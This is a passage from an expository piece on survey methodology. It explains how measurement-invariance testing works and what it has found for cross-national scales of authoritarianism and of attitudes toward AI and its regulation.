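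A list experiment could test this. Respondents would say how many of several bodies, such as universities, hospitals and consumer groups, should help write the rules for AI, and half of them would also see "the government" on their list. Another group should see a harmless addition, such as "engineers' associations", to measure undercounting, as Frye and colleagues recommend. The experiment would need a large sample. Li and colleagues' list estimate, from 12,156 respondents, is uncertain by 5 points either way, while their direct estimate, from 14,368, is uncertain by 0.7. Frye and colleagues' list estimates, from about 1,600 respondents per survey, are typically uncertain by 9 or 10 points. A survey of ordinary size could therefore easily miss a 10-point difference between what people say about state control of AI and what they think.

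## Testing whether the answers measure the same construct

Translation checks and better samples make it more likely that people in different countries are answering the same questions, but they can't guarantee it. Researchers can look for remaining differences statistically by comparing countries' patterns of answers to several items on one topic. If people in one country rate two statements about state control of AI much as people elsewhere do but rate a third far higher, something other than their view of state control is probably affecting their answers to the third.

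### From an attitude to an answer

The test relies on a *factor model*, an equation for how an unobserved attitude produces an answer:

**Answer = intercept + loading × construct + error**

Sokolov (2021), in *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, writes the equation for person *i*, item *j* and group *g*, which here is a country:

**y(i, j, g) = ν(j, g) + λ(j, g) × η(i, g) + ε(i, j, g)**

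- y is the person's answer to the item, such as 5 on a scale from 1 to 7.
- ν (nu) is the *intercept*, the expected answer from someone whose score on the construct is zero.
- λ (lambda) is the *loading*, the number of points by which the expected answer changes when the construct rises by one.
- η (eta) is the person's position on the construct.
- ε (epsilon) is the error, meaning everything else that affected this answer, such as a misreading or a bad mood.

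Each item has its own intercept and loading, which are the same for everyone in a country but may differ between countries.

In this example, the statement that the government should approve AI systems before release has an intercept of 4.0 and a loading of 1. Marta, the invented nurse, distrusts her government, so her attitude toward state control is −1.5 and her expected answer is 4.0 − 1.5 = 2.5. The hospital's new software crashed that morning, which adds an error of 0.5, so she answers 3.

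An attitude has no natural zero or unit, so researchers have to choose both. They often set the average attitude in one country to zero and give one item a loading of 1.

Although nobody can observe the attitude, software can estimate the loadings from how the answers vary together. Under the model, the covariance of two items (a measure of how much their answers rise and fall together) equals the product of their loadings times the variance of the construct. So if the first item's covariance with the second is twice its covariance with the third, the second item's loading is twice the third's.

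Errors cancel out over many respondents, which leaves a simpler equation for a country's average, given by Leitgöb and colleagues:

**Average answer = intercept + loading × average attitude**

A country can therefore have a high average because its people hold the attitude strongly or because the item has a high intercept there.

### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

The civil disobedience item, which reminded some Americans of violence, shows how an item can go wrong to different degrees. It could be part of a scale of attitudes toward authority, along with several items on obedience and respect.

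*Configural invariance* means that the same items reflect the same construct in every country. If Americans' answers to the civil disobedience item depended only on what they think of rioting, the item would have a loading of zero on the construct in the United States, and the scale would lack configural invariance. Configural invariance lets researchers say they are studying the same concept everywhere, but it doesn't let them compare scores.

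*Metric invariance* means that each item also has the same loading in every country. The scale would lack it if attitudes toward authority affected answers about civil disobedience in both the United States and Germany, but less in the United States. With metric invariance, the construct has the same unit in every country, so researchers can compare how strongly it is related to other variables across countries.

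Unequal loadings distort such comparisons. Suppose that in two countries, each extra point of deference goes with an average of half a point more support for state control of AI. In the first country, all three items on state control have a loading of 1, so the average answer rises by 0.5. In the second, one item has a loading of only 0.4, so the average loading is 0.8 and the average answer rises by 0.4. An analyst would wrongly conclude that deference matters less in the second country.

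*Scalar invariance* means that the intercepts are equal as well. It would fail if the item had the same loading in both countries but Americans rated civil disobedience a point lower than Germans with the same attitude toward authority. With scalar invariance, the construct also has the same zero point everywhere, so researchers can compare countries' averages.

The level of invariance a study needs depends on which version of the authority hypothesis it tests. To test whether more deferential countries support state control of AI more, researchers need scalar invariance, because they are comparing averages. To test whether deference is more strongly linked to support for state control in India than in Germany, they need only metric invariance. In either case, the authority scale and the AI scale must both meet the requirement. Sokolov (2019), in *Sensitivity of Goodness of Fit Indices to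 Lack of Measurement Invariance*, notes that comparing how a construct relates to other variables requires invariant measures of those variables too.

Comparing people only with their compatriots makes the task easier because it removes the intercept, which adds the same amount to everyone's answer in a country. Flanders and Nungsari do this by subtracting the country's average from each answer. Unequal intercepts then don't distort the results, but unequal loadings still do.

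### How one item can create or hide a gap

Suppose researchers measure support for state control of AI with three statements, each rated from 1 to 7. The first says that the government should approve AI systems before release, the second that it should be able to order companies to withdraw them, and the third that it should "control" AI. In country B, the word for "control" means little more than "inspect", so people there agree with the third statement more readily.

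All three items have a loading of 1 in both countries. Every intercept is 4.0 except the third item's in country B, which is 4.9. The table shows the average answers if A's average attitude is zero.

| | Country A | Country B, with the same attitude as A | Country B, with an attitude 0.3 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve before release | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Order withdrawal | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| "Control" | 4.0 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
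| Average of the three | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

If people in the two countries have the same attitude, B scores 4.3 and A scores 4.0, which could be mistaken for evidence that people in B want more state control. If people in B actually want less state control, by 0.3 points, both countries score 4.0 and the scores don't show the difference.

The problem is visible in the separate items. When loadings and intercepts are equal, a difference in attitude moves every item with a loading of 1 by the same amount. But when attitudes are the same, B scores higher by 0, 0 and 0.9 points on the three items, and no single difference in attitude can produce that pattern. If the items are equally reliable, a model with equal intercepts fits best with a gap of 0.3 points on every item. That is wrong by 0.3 points on the first two items and 0.6 on the third, so the model fits badly.

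The averages don't show which items are at fault. They would be the same if people in B were 0.9 points more supportive of state control and the first two items had intercepts of only 3.1 there. Analysts tend to prefer the explanation with fewer faulty items, but that is an assumption. Asking respondents what they took "control" to mean would provide better evidence.

*Don't let MI be misunderstood* argues that a lack of invariance is a finding whose cause researchers should investigate, not only an obstacle to comparison. In this example, they would learn that people in B readily accept a state that inspects AI.

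### Running the test

The most common method is *multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis*. "Confirmatory" means that researchers specify in advance which items measure which construct. "Multiple-group" means that they fit the model in several countries together, adding one requirement at a time:

1. Fit the model in each country separately. Check that it fits and that every item has a substantial loading with the expected sign. Leitgöb and colleagues mention a minimum of 0.3 to 0.4 for standardised loadings, which put all items on a common scale.
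2. Fit the model in all the countries together, with each country free to have its own loadings and intercepts. This is the configural model.
3. Require equal loadings, and fit the model again. If it fits almost as well as before, the scale has metric invariance.
4. Require equal intercepts too. If the model still fits almost as well, the scale has scalar invariance.

When people answer by choosing from a few ordered categories, an analyst can replace the intercepts with *thresholds*. A threshold is the point on an underlying continuous scale where a person's answer changes from one category to the next, such as from "disagree" to "agree". Scalar invariance then requires equal thresholds across countries, so that people in every country tick "agree" at the same strength of feeling.

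In practice, each extra requirement makes the fit at least slightly worse, because real countries never match perfectly. The oldest way to judge whether the loss of fit matters is a *chi-square test*, which checks whether chance alone could explain it. This test is too sensitive in large surveys. Sokolov's 2019 paper describes simulations by Rutkowski and Svetina in which the test rejected invariance even in data they had generated to be fully invariant.

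Researchers therefore rely mainly on other indices of how well the model reproduces the data:

- The *comparative fit index* (CFI) shows how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated. It runs from 0 to 1, and analysts usually want at least 0.95, or 0.90 if they are lenient.
- The *root mean square error of approximation* (RMSEA) measures misfit while allowing for the model's complexity. Lower is better, and the usual limit is 0.05, or 0.08 for the lenient.
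- The *standardised root mean square residual* (SRMR) summarises the gaps between the correlations in the data and those that the model predicts. It should be below 0.08.

Steps 3 and 4 depend on how much the fit changes from the previous model. Chen (2007), in *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance*, derived the usual limits from simulations of only two groups. Rutkowski and Svetina (2014) simulated 10 and 20 groups and recommended looser limits for the loadings. A scale fails if the CFI falls by more than the first figure in the table and another index rises by more than its own limit.

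| Requirement | Usual limits | Limits for many groups |
|---|---|---|
| Equal loadings | CFI 0.010, with RMSEA 0.015 or SRMR 0.030 | CFI 0.020, with RMSEA 0.030 |
| Equal intercepts | CFI 0.010, with RMSEA 0.015 or SRMR 0.010 | CFI 0.010, with RMSEA 0.010 |

Summaries of these limits don't always agree. For equal intercepts, Sokolov gives 0.030 for the SRMR in the first column and 0.020 for the CFI in the second.

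The choice of limits can decide the result. Here are invented figures for a four-item scale in 20 countries, with 1,000 respondents in each:

| Model | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0.995 | 0.055 |
| Metric | 0.980 | 0.071 |
| Scalar | 0.915 | 0.116 |

Requiring equal loadings lowers the CFI by 0.015 and raises the RMSEA by 0.016. The scale therefore has metric invariance by the looser limits but not by Chen's, and the analyst can compare relationships across the 20 countries only under the looser limits. Requiring equal intercepts as well lowers the CFI by another 0.065 and raises the RMSEA by 0.045, so the scale lacks scalar invariance under either set of limits. Someone who looked only at the scalar model's CFI of 0.915 could miss this, since it is above the lenient minimum of 0.90.

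Methodologists have also proposed much stricter limits. *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance* (Meade, Johnson and Braddy, 2008) found that a CFI change of 0.002 worked well in simulations. In 2017, Rutkowski and Svetina recommended 0.004, a fifth of their earlier limit for loadings, for an estimation method designed for ordered categories. Anyone who reads that a scale "passed" therefore needs to know how the analyst estimated the model and which limits they used.

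Sokolov ran simulations that resemble large international surveys more closely than earlier ones did, with 10 to 50 groups and a construct measured by four items with four answer categories each. The earlier simulations made some items perfectly invariant and shifted others by a fixed amount, while Sokolov let every item vary a little from group to group, as real items probably do. The CFI generally distinguished fully invariant data from data with large differences between groups, but it sometimes missed small differences. The RMSEA did worse, especially when the model had other faults. The number of groups and the other faults also affected the indices in complicated ways, so Sokolov warns against treating any cutoff as universal, including those the paper suggests.

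A *permutation test* avoids fixed limits. A computer shuffles respondents between countries many times and records how much the fit changes when country makes no difference. If the real change is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is unlikely to explain it. But with tens of thousands of respondents, even a trivial difference between countries can exceed what chance would produce, so the analyst still has to judge whether the difference is big enough to matter.

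In *A meeting report*, a summary of a 2018 conference at the OECD, Avvisati, Le Donné and Paccagnella write that formal tests very often reject the assumption of comparability in large international surveys. Finding out whether scales of authority and AI attitudes do any better requires looking at studies that have tested those scales.

### Why single questions escape the test

Most polls on AI have only one question per topic, which is too few for the test. Suppose country B averages 4.9 on a question and country A averages 4.0. People in B may have a stronger attitude, or the question may have a higher intercept there. One average per country isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

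With *k* items, requiring equal intercepts gives *k* − 1 checks for each country after the first. The requirement imposes *k* constraints, but one is used to estimate the country's average attitude, which is free to differ. One item therefore gives no checks. Two items give one check, which can show that an item's intercept differs between countries, but not which item's.

Researchers need a fourth item to test how well the basic model fits in each country. Within one country, three items provide six numbers (three variances and three covariances), and the model estimates six unknowns from them (three loadings and three error variances), so it can normally reproduce the data exactly, whether or not the items belong together.

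The World Values Survey's question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity is a single item, as is Pew's question on whether respondents trust their own country to regulate AI. The questions about greater respect for authority and a strong leader are also single items when analysts use them alone. This test can't show whether single items work equally well everywhere, so researchers have to rely on other evidence, such as interviews about what respondents thought the questions meant.

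### What a passed test can hide

The test compares items only with each other, so even with many items, it can't distinguish a bias that affects all of them equally from a real difference. If all three items on state control had an intercept of 4.3 in country B, people there would score 0.3 points higher than people in A on every item. The same pattern would appear if they wanted more state control, so the scale would pass the test.

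Some response biases can raise a country's average without worsening the fit of the measurement model. This happens if respondents under an authoritarian government exaggerate their support for the state by the same amount on every item. It also happens if respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of content and all the statements favour state control.

With a balanced scale, the test of equal intercepts can make the opposite error and reject a correct comparison. Suppose a scale has two statements for state control and two against. People in countries A and B hold the same views, but a tendency to agree adds half a point to every answer in B. After the analyst reverses the scoring of the statements against state control, B is half a point higher on two items and half a point lower on the other two. The countries' averages across all four items are correctly equal, but the scale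 fails the test because the difference between the countries varies by item. If all four statements favoured state control, the test would accept an incorrect comparison.

Standard tests can also miss differences in loadings. If all three loadings were 0.5 in country B instead of 1, as in country A, the covariances between items would be a quarter as large as in A. They would be just as small if the loadings were 1 and people's attitudes in B were half as spread out. Klößner and Klopp (2017), in *Metric Measurement Invariance of Latent Variables*, point out that these tests therefore establish only that loadings are proportional across countries. To conclude that they are equal, researchers have to assume that one reference item has the same loading everywhere.

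### Measuring the wrong thing consistently

A scale can pass the test and still measure something other than its designers intended. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (2020) describes an extreme case, in which researchers gave 610 people eight items that replaced the word "intelligence" with the invented word "gavagai". The study followed work by Andrew Maul showing that sets of nonsense items can have excellent statistical properties. One possible reason is that people who don't know what a word means pick an answer to the first item and then repeat it to be consistent.

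Some respondents know little about AI, like many in Pew's Indian sample. If they answered four questions about government regulation of AI based on general confidence in their country, their answers would correlate strongly and could fit the factor model very well. If this happened in every country, the scale might even pass every level of measurement invariance testing. It would then be a comparable measure of confidence in one's country, even though it was labeled as support for AI regulation.

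A failed test is more informative. *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024) reports five experiments on whether the method can detect known differences in what questions measure. In one, participants answered questions about either the meaning of life or the meaning of "gavagai". When the researchers analysed the two sets as one questionnaire, invariance failed badly. In two others, some participants watched a video that explained the rules of a type of visual puzzle. Their puzzle scores were then too high for their level of intelligence, and invariance failed again.

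The puzzle experiments resemble the item on "control" because an outside influence raised one result without changing the others. They are good evidence that the test can detect such influences. They don't show that it would detect an influence on every item at once, or that a scale that passes the test measures the construct it is named after.

### When the test may not apply

The factor model suits only reflective scales, so a failed test is weak evidence that formative measures, such as Welzel's index of emancipative values, aren't comparable, because their items needn't correlate. Sokolov suggests judging whether such measures are comparable by whether they correlate with other variables as theory predicts.

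*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) goes further and argues that invariance testing is rarely appropriate for comparative research in psychology. On this view, the standards come from high-stakes decisions about individuals, where someone could unfairly lose a place or a job because of a biased test, and rest on assumptions that usually don't matter when comparing societies. The proposed alternative is again to check whether a scale relates to other variables as expected. The article's example is a scale of *system justification*, the tendency to see the existing social order as fair.

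The first part of this argument is somewhat persuasive, because a small bias that would be unfair to a job applicant may hardly change a country's average. But validating a scale by its correlations with other variables could make a study of the authority hypothesis circular. If researchers accept an authority scale as comparable because high scorers in every country want the state to control AI, they can't then use the same correlation as evidence that deference leads people to want state control. They would have to validate the scale separately in each country against something else, such as whether high scorers obey officials' instructions.

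## What the tests have found for authority scales and AI scales

Several measures of authority attitudes have failed tests of measurement invariance, two of them at the first step. A newer scale did better, but only in a comparison of Britain and Germany. Results for AI scales are mixed, and these scales measure acceptance of AI or confidence in using it, not views on who should control it.

### Child-rearing questions among Black and White Americans

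Black Americans consistently score higher than any other racial group on the child-rearing scale, which has people choose between qualities such as self-reliance and obedience. *Understanding Authoritarianism and Christian Nationalism by Race*, from the American polling organisation PRRI, lists this among the scale's limitations.

*Authoritarianism in Black and White* (Pérez and Hetherington, 2014) argues that the gap in authoritarianism scores between Black and White Americans is "largely a measurement artifact". In their view, the scale depends on a metaphor in which someone who wants to enforce conformity in children supposedly also wants to enforce it in people of lower social standing, taking the viewpoint of the more powerful side in both cases. White parents are on the more powerful side both at home and in society. Black parents also have authority at home, but their group has less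 power outside it, so their wish for an obedient child may have little to do with politics.

Their multiple-group factor analysis found that Black and White respondents interpreted the items differently. Scores on the scale correlated highly with related attitudes among White respondents but rarely among Black respondents. An experiment on illegal immigration also produced different patterns of intolerance in the two groups.

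Chase-Sosnoff (2019), in *The Effect of Perceived Discrimination on Authoritarianism Among Stigmatized Racial Minorities*, thinks the gap in authoritarianism between stigmatised minorities and White Americans is real. She argues that people value conformity more when they feel their group is threatened, and that discrimination is such a threat. An earlier experiment by P. J. Henry fits this explanation. Affirming people's self-worth lowered authoritarianism among stigmatised minorities but not among White Americans, which closed the gap.

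Chase-Sosnoff also reads Pérez and Hetherington's correlations differently. Wherever the correlations were statistically significant in both groups, they had the same sign, and those among Black respondents were only about 0.13 weaker on average. Correlations normally weaken somewhat when most of a group scores high, because the scores vary less. Older scales of authoritarianism show the same racial gap, although they don't rely on the child-rearing metaphor.

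The matching signs suggest that the scale measures something similar in both groups. But the test can fail without the items changing their meaning completely, since unequal loadings or intercepts are enough. The older scales are also weak evidence for a real gap unless they are themselves comparable between the groups. If the test fails, the true gap could be smaller or larger than the observed one, so the factor analysis alone can't justify the word "largely".

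Pérez and Hetherington also tried two single questions about respect for authority. Chase-Sosnoff objects that Black respondents might think of either authorities in the country as a whole, whom they may associate with oppression, or authorities within their own community. The World Values Survey's question about greater respect for authority has the same ambiguity.

This dispute matters for the authority hypothesis because both groups live in the same country. Comparing people only with their compatriots removes differences between countries, but an item can still work differently for two groups of Americans. If the scale's loadings are weaker among Black respondents, deference will seem to influence their views about AI less than it does.

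### The same questions outside the United States

In *The Child-Rearing Scale as a Measure of Authoritarianism in a Non-Western Context* (2023), Zhirkov, Ponarin and Rivera tested the scale in Russia, which interested them because of its long history of left-wing authoritarian rule. They combined surveys of the general public and of Russian elites from 2020. According to Hamilton College, where Rivera teaches, they replicated the scale's overall structure and judged it valid outside the United States, but some items worked differently among elites than among the public.

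This is encouraging for studies within Russia, but it doesn't show that Russian and American averages are comparable. Testing that would require fitting the model to data from both countries together. The difference between elites and the public could also mislead AI policy researchers who test whether officials are more deferential than the citizens they govern.

The scale began as a combination of four child qualities from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. Bizumic and Duckitt (2018), in *Investigating Right Wing Authoritarianism With a Very Short Authoritarianism Scale*, cite an analysis of that early version in which Cronbach's alpha was only 0.26. Alpha measures how consistent a set of items is, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. With four items, an alpha of 0.26 implies an average correlation between items of about 0.08, so a person's answer on one quality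 barely predicts their answer on another. The survey lets people choose at most five qualities, which may partly explain the low alpha.

The later version, which makes people choose between paired qualities, usually has an alpha between 0.54 and 0.66, which implies average correlations of roughly 0.23 to 0.33 between its items. This is better than the earlier version but still below the usual standard. Bizumic and Duckitt also cite correlations of 0.38 to 0.55 between the later version and scales of right-wing authoritarianism. The two kinds of measure therefore share only about 14 to 30% of their variance, so a study could easily find that one is linked to views on AI and the other is not.

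### Right-wing authoritarianism in Britain and Germany

In *Authoritarianism Short Scale (KSA-3)*, Nießen, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) translated nine German statements into English and presented the statements to 468 people in the United Kingdom and 474 in Germany. The statements cover the three attitudes that Altemeyer found to occur together: aggression, submission and conventionalism.

The structure proposed by the scale's German developers fitted poorly in both countries, mainly because of the statement "We need strong leaders so that we can live safely in society". The developers had meant it to measure submission, but people's answers were more closely related to their views on punishing misfits and troublemakers. After Nießen and colleagues moved the statement to the aggression group, the fit became acceptable and the scale reached *partial scalar invariance*. This means some loadings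 or intercepts differed between the countries, but enough were equal for the researchers to consider the averages comparable.

A person may want a strong leader mainly to deal harshly with other people, without wanting to take orders themselves, so agreement with the strong-leader statement could mislead researchers who study AI.

The two remaining statements on submission fit the authority hypothesis better. One is that people should leave important decisions to their leaders, and the other is that we should be grateful for leaders telling us exactly what to do. On a scale from 1 to 5, Germans averaged 0.08 points higher than Britons on the first and 0.35 points higher on the second. If the two statements have similar loadings, a difference in submissiveness should have shifted both averages by about the same amount. Whether Germans look barely or clearly more submissive than Britons therefore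 depends on which statement a survey includes.

All nine statements are also worded in the same direction, so a general habit of agreeing would raise the score without necessarily worsening the model's fit. Bizumic and Duckitt's own scale avoids this problem by including one statement for and one against each of the three attitudes, six in all. Across four samples with 1,601 people from three countries, they found the expected structure of three related attitudes under one general attitude. This is roughly what configural invariance requires, but it isn't evidence for the stricter levels.

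### Obedience in measures of values and democracy

The broadest comparisons use the World Values Survey. In *The Index of Emancipative Values*, Sokolov (2018) analysed Welzel's twelve-item index using data collected from more than 300,000 respondents in 99 countries between 1995 and 2014. The index lacked even configural invariance across Welzel's ten cultural zones, so Sokolov saw no need to test for equal loadings and intercepts.

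Welzel reported loadings above 0.5 for all the items, and above 0.7 for most. He used an exploratory method, which searches for the grouping that explains the most variance. Sokolov specified Welzel's grouping in advance and tested how well it fitted. Many loadings then fell below 0.5, and some below 0.3. Loadings were especially low for the items on giving people a voice, all but one of which fell below 0.5. Welzel can reply that his index is formative, so its items needn't correlate. But a researcher who treats a low score as a sign of deference assumes that a common attitude underlies the answers, and these results count against that assumption.

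Sokolov's later study of ideas about democracy, published in 2021, used the survey's sixth wave, with 89,565 respondents in 60 countries. People rated from 1 to 10 how essential six things are to democracy. Three belong to the usual liberal idea of democracy: free elections, civil rights that protect people from state oppression, and equal rights for women. The other three represent authoritarian ideas of it:

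- Religious authorities ultimately interpret the laws.
- The army takes over when government is incompetent.
- People obey their rulers.

Obedience was the hardest item to place. In the combined data, it loaded 0.47 on the authoritarian idea and 0.23 on the liberal one. The model fitted much better once Sokolov let the item reflect both, with the CFI rising from 0.928 to 0.976. Sokolov points out that every political system, including a democracy, needs some obedience. Someone who calls obedience essential may therefore mean only that people should follow laws passed by an elected parliament.

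Sokolov then fitted this improved model separately in 58 countries, leaving out China and Egypt, where interviewers hadn't asked about the army. The loadings of the three authoritarian items varied greatly between countries and sometimes changed sign. Where a loading is negative, people who lean more toward the authoritarian idea agree with that item less. The scale therefore lacked configural invariance. Its national averages range from 2.26 in Germany to 7.22 in Pakistan, a spread that could easily lead someone to rank countries on a score that doesn't reflect the same attitude in every country.

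The liberal items did better. Their loadings were positive in every country except Haiti, and were positive there too when Sokolov analysed the liberal items alone. But the items failed the test of equal loadings across all 60 countries. Letting the loading for women's rights vary gave a mixed result that might count as partial metric invariance. The items failed the test of equal intercepts even when the intercept for women's rights could vary, with the CFI falling by 0.069, far more than the usual limit of 0.010.

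Both studies use measures that combine obedience with other subjects, from abortion to military rule, and that combination may have caused the failure. The studies therefore don't show that attitudes toward obedience are impossible to compare. Testing that would require several items about obedience, and each measure has only one.

### A general AI attitude scale in three countries

Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) tested a four-statement scale of general attitudes toward AI on 511 people in Poland, 230 in the United Kingdom and 300 in the United States. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (don't agree at all) to 10 (agree completely). The table gives the averages.

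| Statement | Poland | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve my life | 5.35 | 5.06 | 5.80 |
| AI will improve my work | 4.98 | 5.09 | 5.53 |
| I will use AI technology in the future | 5.83 | 6.19 | 7.14 |
| AI technology is positive for humanity | 5.66 | 5.57 | 6.17 |

Talik and colleagues found that the scale had configural invariance across the three countries. When they required equal loadings, the RMSEA rose by 0.031, above their limit of 0.015. They traced the problem to the statement about humanity, and letting its loading vary between countries gave the scale partial metric invariance. Requiring equal intercepts then lowered the CFI by 0.025 and raised the RMSEA by 0.060, so the scale did not have scalar invariance. They advise against comparing the three countries' averages.

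Talik and colleagues suggest that the scale combines two attitudes. Three of its statements are about the respondent's own life, while the fourth is about humanity, and cultures may differ in what they consider good for it. If they are right, such differences could also affect answers to the World Values Survey's question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity, and that question has no companion items that could reveal them.

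The evidence against the humanity statement is weaker than it looks, however. Requiring equal loadings lowered the CFI by only 0.003, so the scale would have passed under the common rule that it fails only if the changes in the CFI and another index both exceed their limits. The Polish wording might also explain some of the difference. After a slash, it adds that AI "brings humanity benefits", which is more concrete than anything in the English version.

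The averages also suggest that the main obstacle to comparing countries is a different statement, the one about future use of AI. Americans scored about half a point higher than Poles on the statements about their lives, their work and humanity, but 1.31 points higher on future use. Britons' lead over Poles was also largest on future use. People may expect to use AI because their employer requires it or because it comes with their phone, even if they don't like it. That would raise the statement's intercept wherever AI is more common. This is an inference from the averages, but it means that a personal question isn't automatically comparable across countries.

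The scalar test may also have been too strict. With four statements and three countries, requiring equal intercepts should add six checks (three for each country after the first), but Talik and colleagues' scalar model had ten more than their partial metric model. Two of the extra four would come from making the humanity statement's loading equal across countries again. The other two could come from requiring the same average attitude in every country, which would have counted a real difference in attitude against the scale. The uneven gaps between statements suggest that the scale would probably have failed a less strict test too.

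### Confidence in learning AI in twelve countries

Oksanen, Osma and colleagues had more success with a narrower subject in *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide* (2026). Their scale measures people's confidence that they can learn to use AI. Each of its five statements begins "I'm confident in my ability to" and names a task, such as learning to use new AI technologies "if necessary" or "to solve a problem". In late 2024, 13,796 people in 12 countries on six continents rated the statements from 1 to 7.

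The scale narrowly reached scalar invariance. Requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI by 0.009, within the limit of 0.010. The scale failed the test of *strict invariance*, which also requires equal error variances, but averages can be compared without it. The table compares the scale's fit with that of the general attitude scale.

| Model | General attitude, 3 countries: CFI | General attitude, 3 countries: RMSEA | Confidence, 12 countries: CFI | Confidence, 12 countries: RMSEA |
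|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.989 | 0.109 |
| Metric | 0.997 | 0.031 | 0.988 | 0.087 |
| Partial metric | 1.000 | 0.007 | Not needed | Not needed |
| Scalar | 0.975 | 0.067 | 0.979 | 0.097 |

The scalar models of the two scales fit about equally well by the CFI, and the general attitude scale, which failed, fits better by the RMSEA. The results differ mainly because the test measures how much the fit worsens at each step. The general attitude scale started from a nearly perfect fit, partly because Talik and colleagues had let the errors of two statements correlate after seeing the Polish data. The confidence scale started from a worse fit, which had less room to worsen. Its configural RMSEA was 0.109, slightly above even the lenient limit of 0.10 that Oksanen and colleagues adopted. "Passed" and "failed" therefore exaggerate the contrast, although keeping the fit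 nearly constant is harder across 12 countries than across three.

The confidence scale did even better within one country, reaching strict invariance across five Finnish samples with hardly any change in fit at any step. This suggests that language and national circumstances account for some of the differences between the 12 countries.

Passing the invariance test also doesn't rule out a bias that affects all five statements equally. Average total scores ran from 19.3 in Japan to 28.7 in Brazil, on a scale from 5 to 35. Brazilians may really be more confident, but modesty in Japan or a habit of agreeing in Brazil could have produced some of the gap. The samples from Brazil and South Africa, the two countries with the highest averages, also included too many educated people with good access to technology, which invariance testing can't correct.

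### Why a narrow personal question may be easier to compare

These results suggest, but don't prove, that people in different countries answer narrow questions about themselves more similarly than they answer broad questions about society. When people are asked whether they could learn to use a tool, they can draw on their experience with phones and computers. To answer whether AI is good for humanity, they have to decide whose welfare counts and over what period, and they may be thinking of hospitals, unemployment or war.

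Questions about authority pose a further difficulty because rulers, armies and governments differ between countries. "People obey their rulers" describes law-abiding behaviour in one country and submission to a dictator in another. Two people with the same attitude toward authority could sensibly give different answers because they live under different governments, and better translation would not solve this problem.

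But the two AI scales also differ in how varied their statements are. The confidence statements are almost paraphrases of one another, and the scale's alpha is at least 0.94 in every country. If the word for "confident" sounds boastful in some language, it will lower all five answers together without worsening the fit. The general attitude statements are more varied, so there are more ways for answers to one to shift separately from the rest. Some of the confidence scale's success may therefore come from repetition. A fairer comparison would give the same people equally varied sets of personal and social statements.

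If the inference is right, it is a problem for the authority hypothesis, because attitudes toward authority and views on who should control AI are both broad social questions. A researcher could instead ask about a specific situation, such as whether the respondent would follow an official's instruction to stop using an AI tool. The answers might be easier to compare across countries, but they would measure willingness to comply, and someone willing to comply may still want a different body to make the rules.

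### Oversight preferences and power distance

The surveys by Pew Research Center and by Lundgren and Tallberg contain no tested multi-item scale of oversight preference. Pew's respondents rated four possible regulators, but these ratings may not reflect a single attitude. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents chose between proposals, but their choices can't show whether people in China and Germany mean the same thing by "government authorities".

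To fill this gap, researchers would need a separate set of statements about each body. For example, one set could cover whether the government should approve AI systems, inspect them and order companies to withdraw them, and a matching set could cover an international agency. Researchers could then test each set across countries before comparing support for the bodies.

Hofstede's power distance index gives no score for individuals, so a test of individuals' answers can't assess it. GLOBE's five-item power distance scales suit the test better, but their scores come from managers, so even a good result wouldn't show whether the questions work the same way for everyone else.

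Talik and colleagues suggest that people in egalitarian cultures might see AI as a way to spread information and decision-making, while people in cultures with high power distance might see it as reinforcing existing hierarchies. Comparing national averages on their attitude scale can't test this, because the scale failed the test of scalar invariance. It also has no items on whether AI strengthens hierarchies or whether people would welcome that.

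## Comparing countries after a failed test

Researchers usually run these surveys to compare countries, so they seldom give up when their scale fails the test of equal intercepts. They can drop the problematic items or countries, let a few items work differently across countries, allow many small differences, or use a method called alignment. Each option suits a different kind of failure. Sokolov notes that some methodologists expect a study's main conclusions to hold in many cases despite a failed test. But nobody can tell in advance which cases those are, so researchers should try more than one approach and report how much their results change.

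### Dropping items or countries

Dropping an item works well when researchers know why it isn't comparable across countries and the remaining items still cover the construct. In the invented three-item scale of support for state control of AI, country B's word for "control" means little more than "inspect". Removing the "control" item fixes the comparison and loses little, because the other two items name specific powers (approving AI systems and ordering their withdrawal). But a scale of three or four items can't lose many, and the problem item may be the important one. An authority scale without its question on obedience, for example, might be easier to compare but miss too much of the construct for the comparison to be of much use.

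Dropping countries limits the conclusion to those that remain, and technical choices can determine which ones remain. In *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, Yang and Ma (2026) fitted the measurement model separately in each of the 68 countries and regions in a survey and kept those where it fitted acceptably. When they weighted the samples to resemble the population, 37 places passed, compared with 56 without weights. China, India and Japan passed only without weights, and eight of the 12 African countries were excluded when weights were used.

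Keeping only the 24 places that met a stricter standard of fit didn't solve the problem either, because the scale again failed the test of equal intercepts. Dropping countries is a particular problem for testing the authority hypothesis, since the places with the most unusual attitudes toward authority may be the first to be dropped.

### Letting some items differ

Under *partial invariance*, researchers let the loadings or intercepts of the worst-fitting items differ between countries and keep the rest equal. The comparison depends on the items kept equal, called *anchors*. Sokolov gives the usual rule that at least half of a construct's items should work the same way in every country.

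Analysts often use software to identify which items to free, one at a time, until the model fits. Critics object that this procedure fits chance patterns in one sample, so a new survey might point to different items. Partial invariance is more convincing when researchers have a reason to distrust an item before they see the results, for example because people misunderstood it in interviews.

Zheng (2026), in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, used anchors to revisit the gap between Black and White Americans on the child-rearing scale, with data from four surveys from 2008 and 2016. Some items had different thresholds in the two groups. After Zheng allowed for this, the gap shrank but didn't disappear. Both sides of the earlier dispute were therefore partly right, Pérez and Hetherington in saying that the scale distorts the gap and Chase-Sosnoff in saying that the gap is real.

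The corrected measure was also more strongly related to policy opinions than ordinary scores. A study that used ordinary scores to predict views on AI might underestimate the connection in the same way. But Zheng found that the size and direction of the items' bias varied between surveys, so researchers can't borrow a correction from an earlier study. The result also depends on the anchors working the same way in both groups, and a four-item scale has few other items to check them against.

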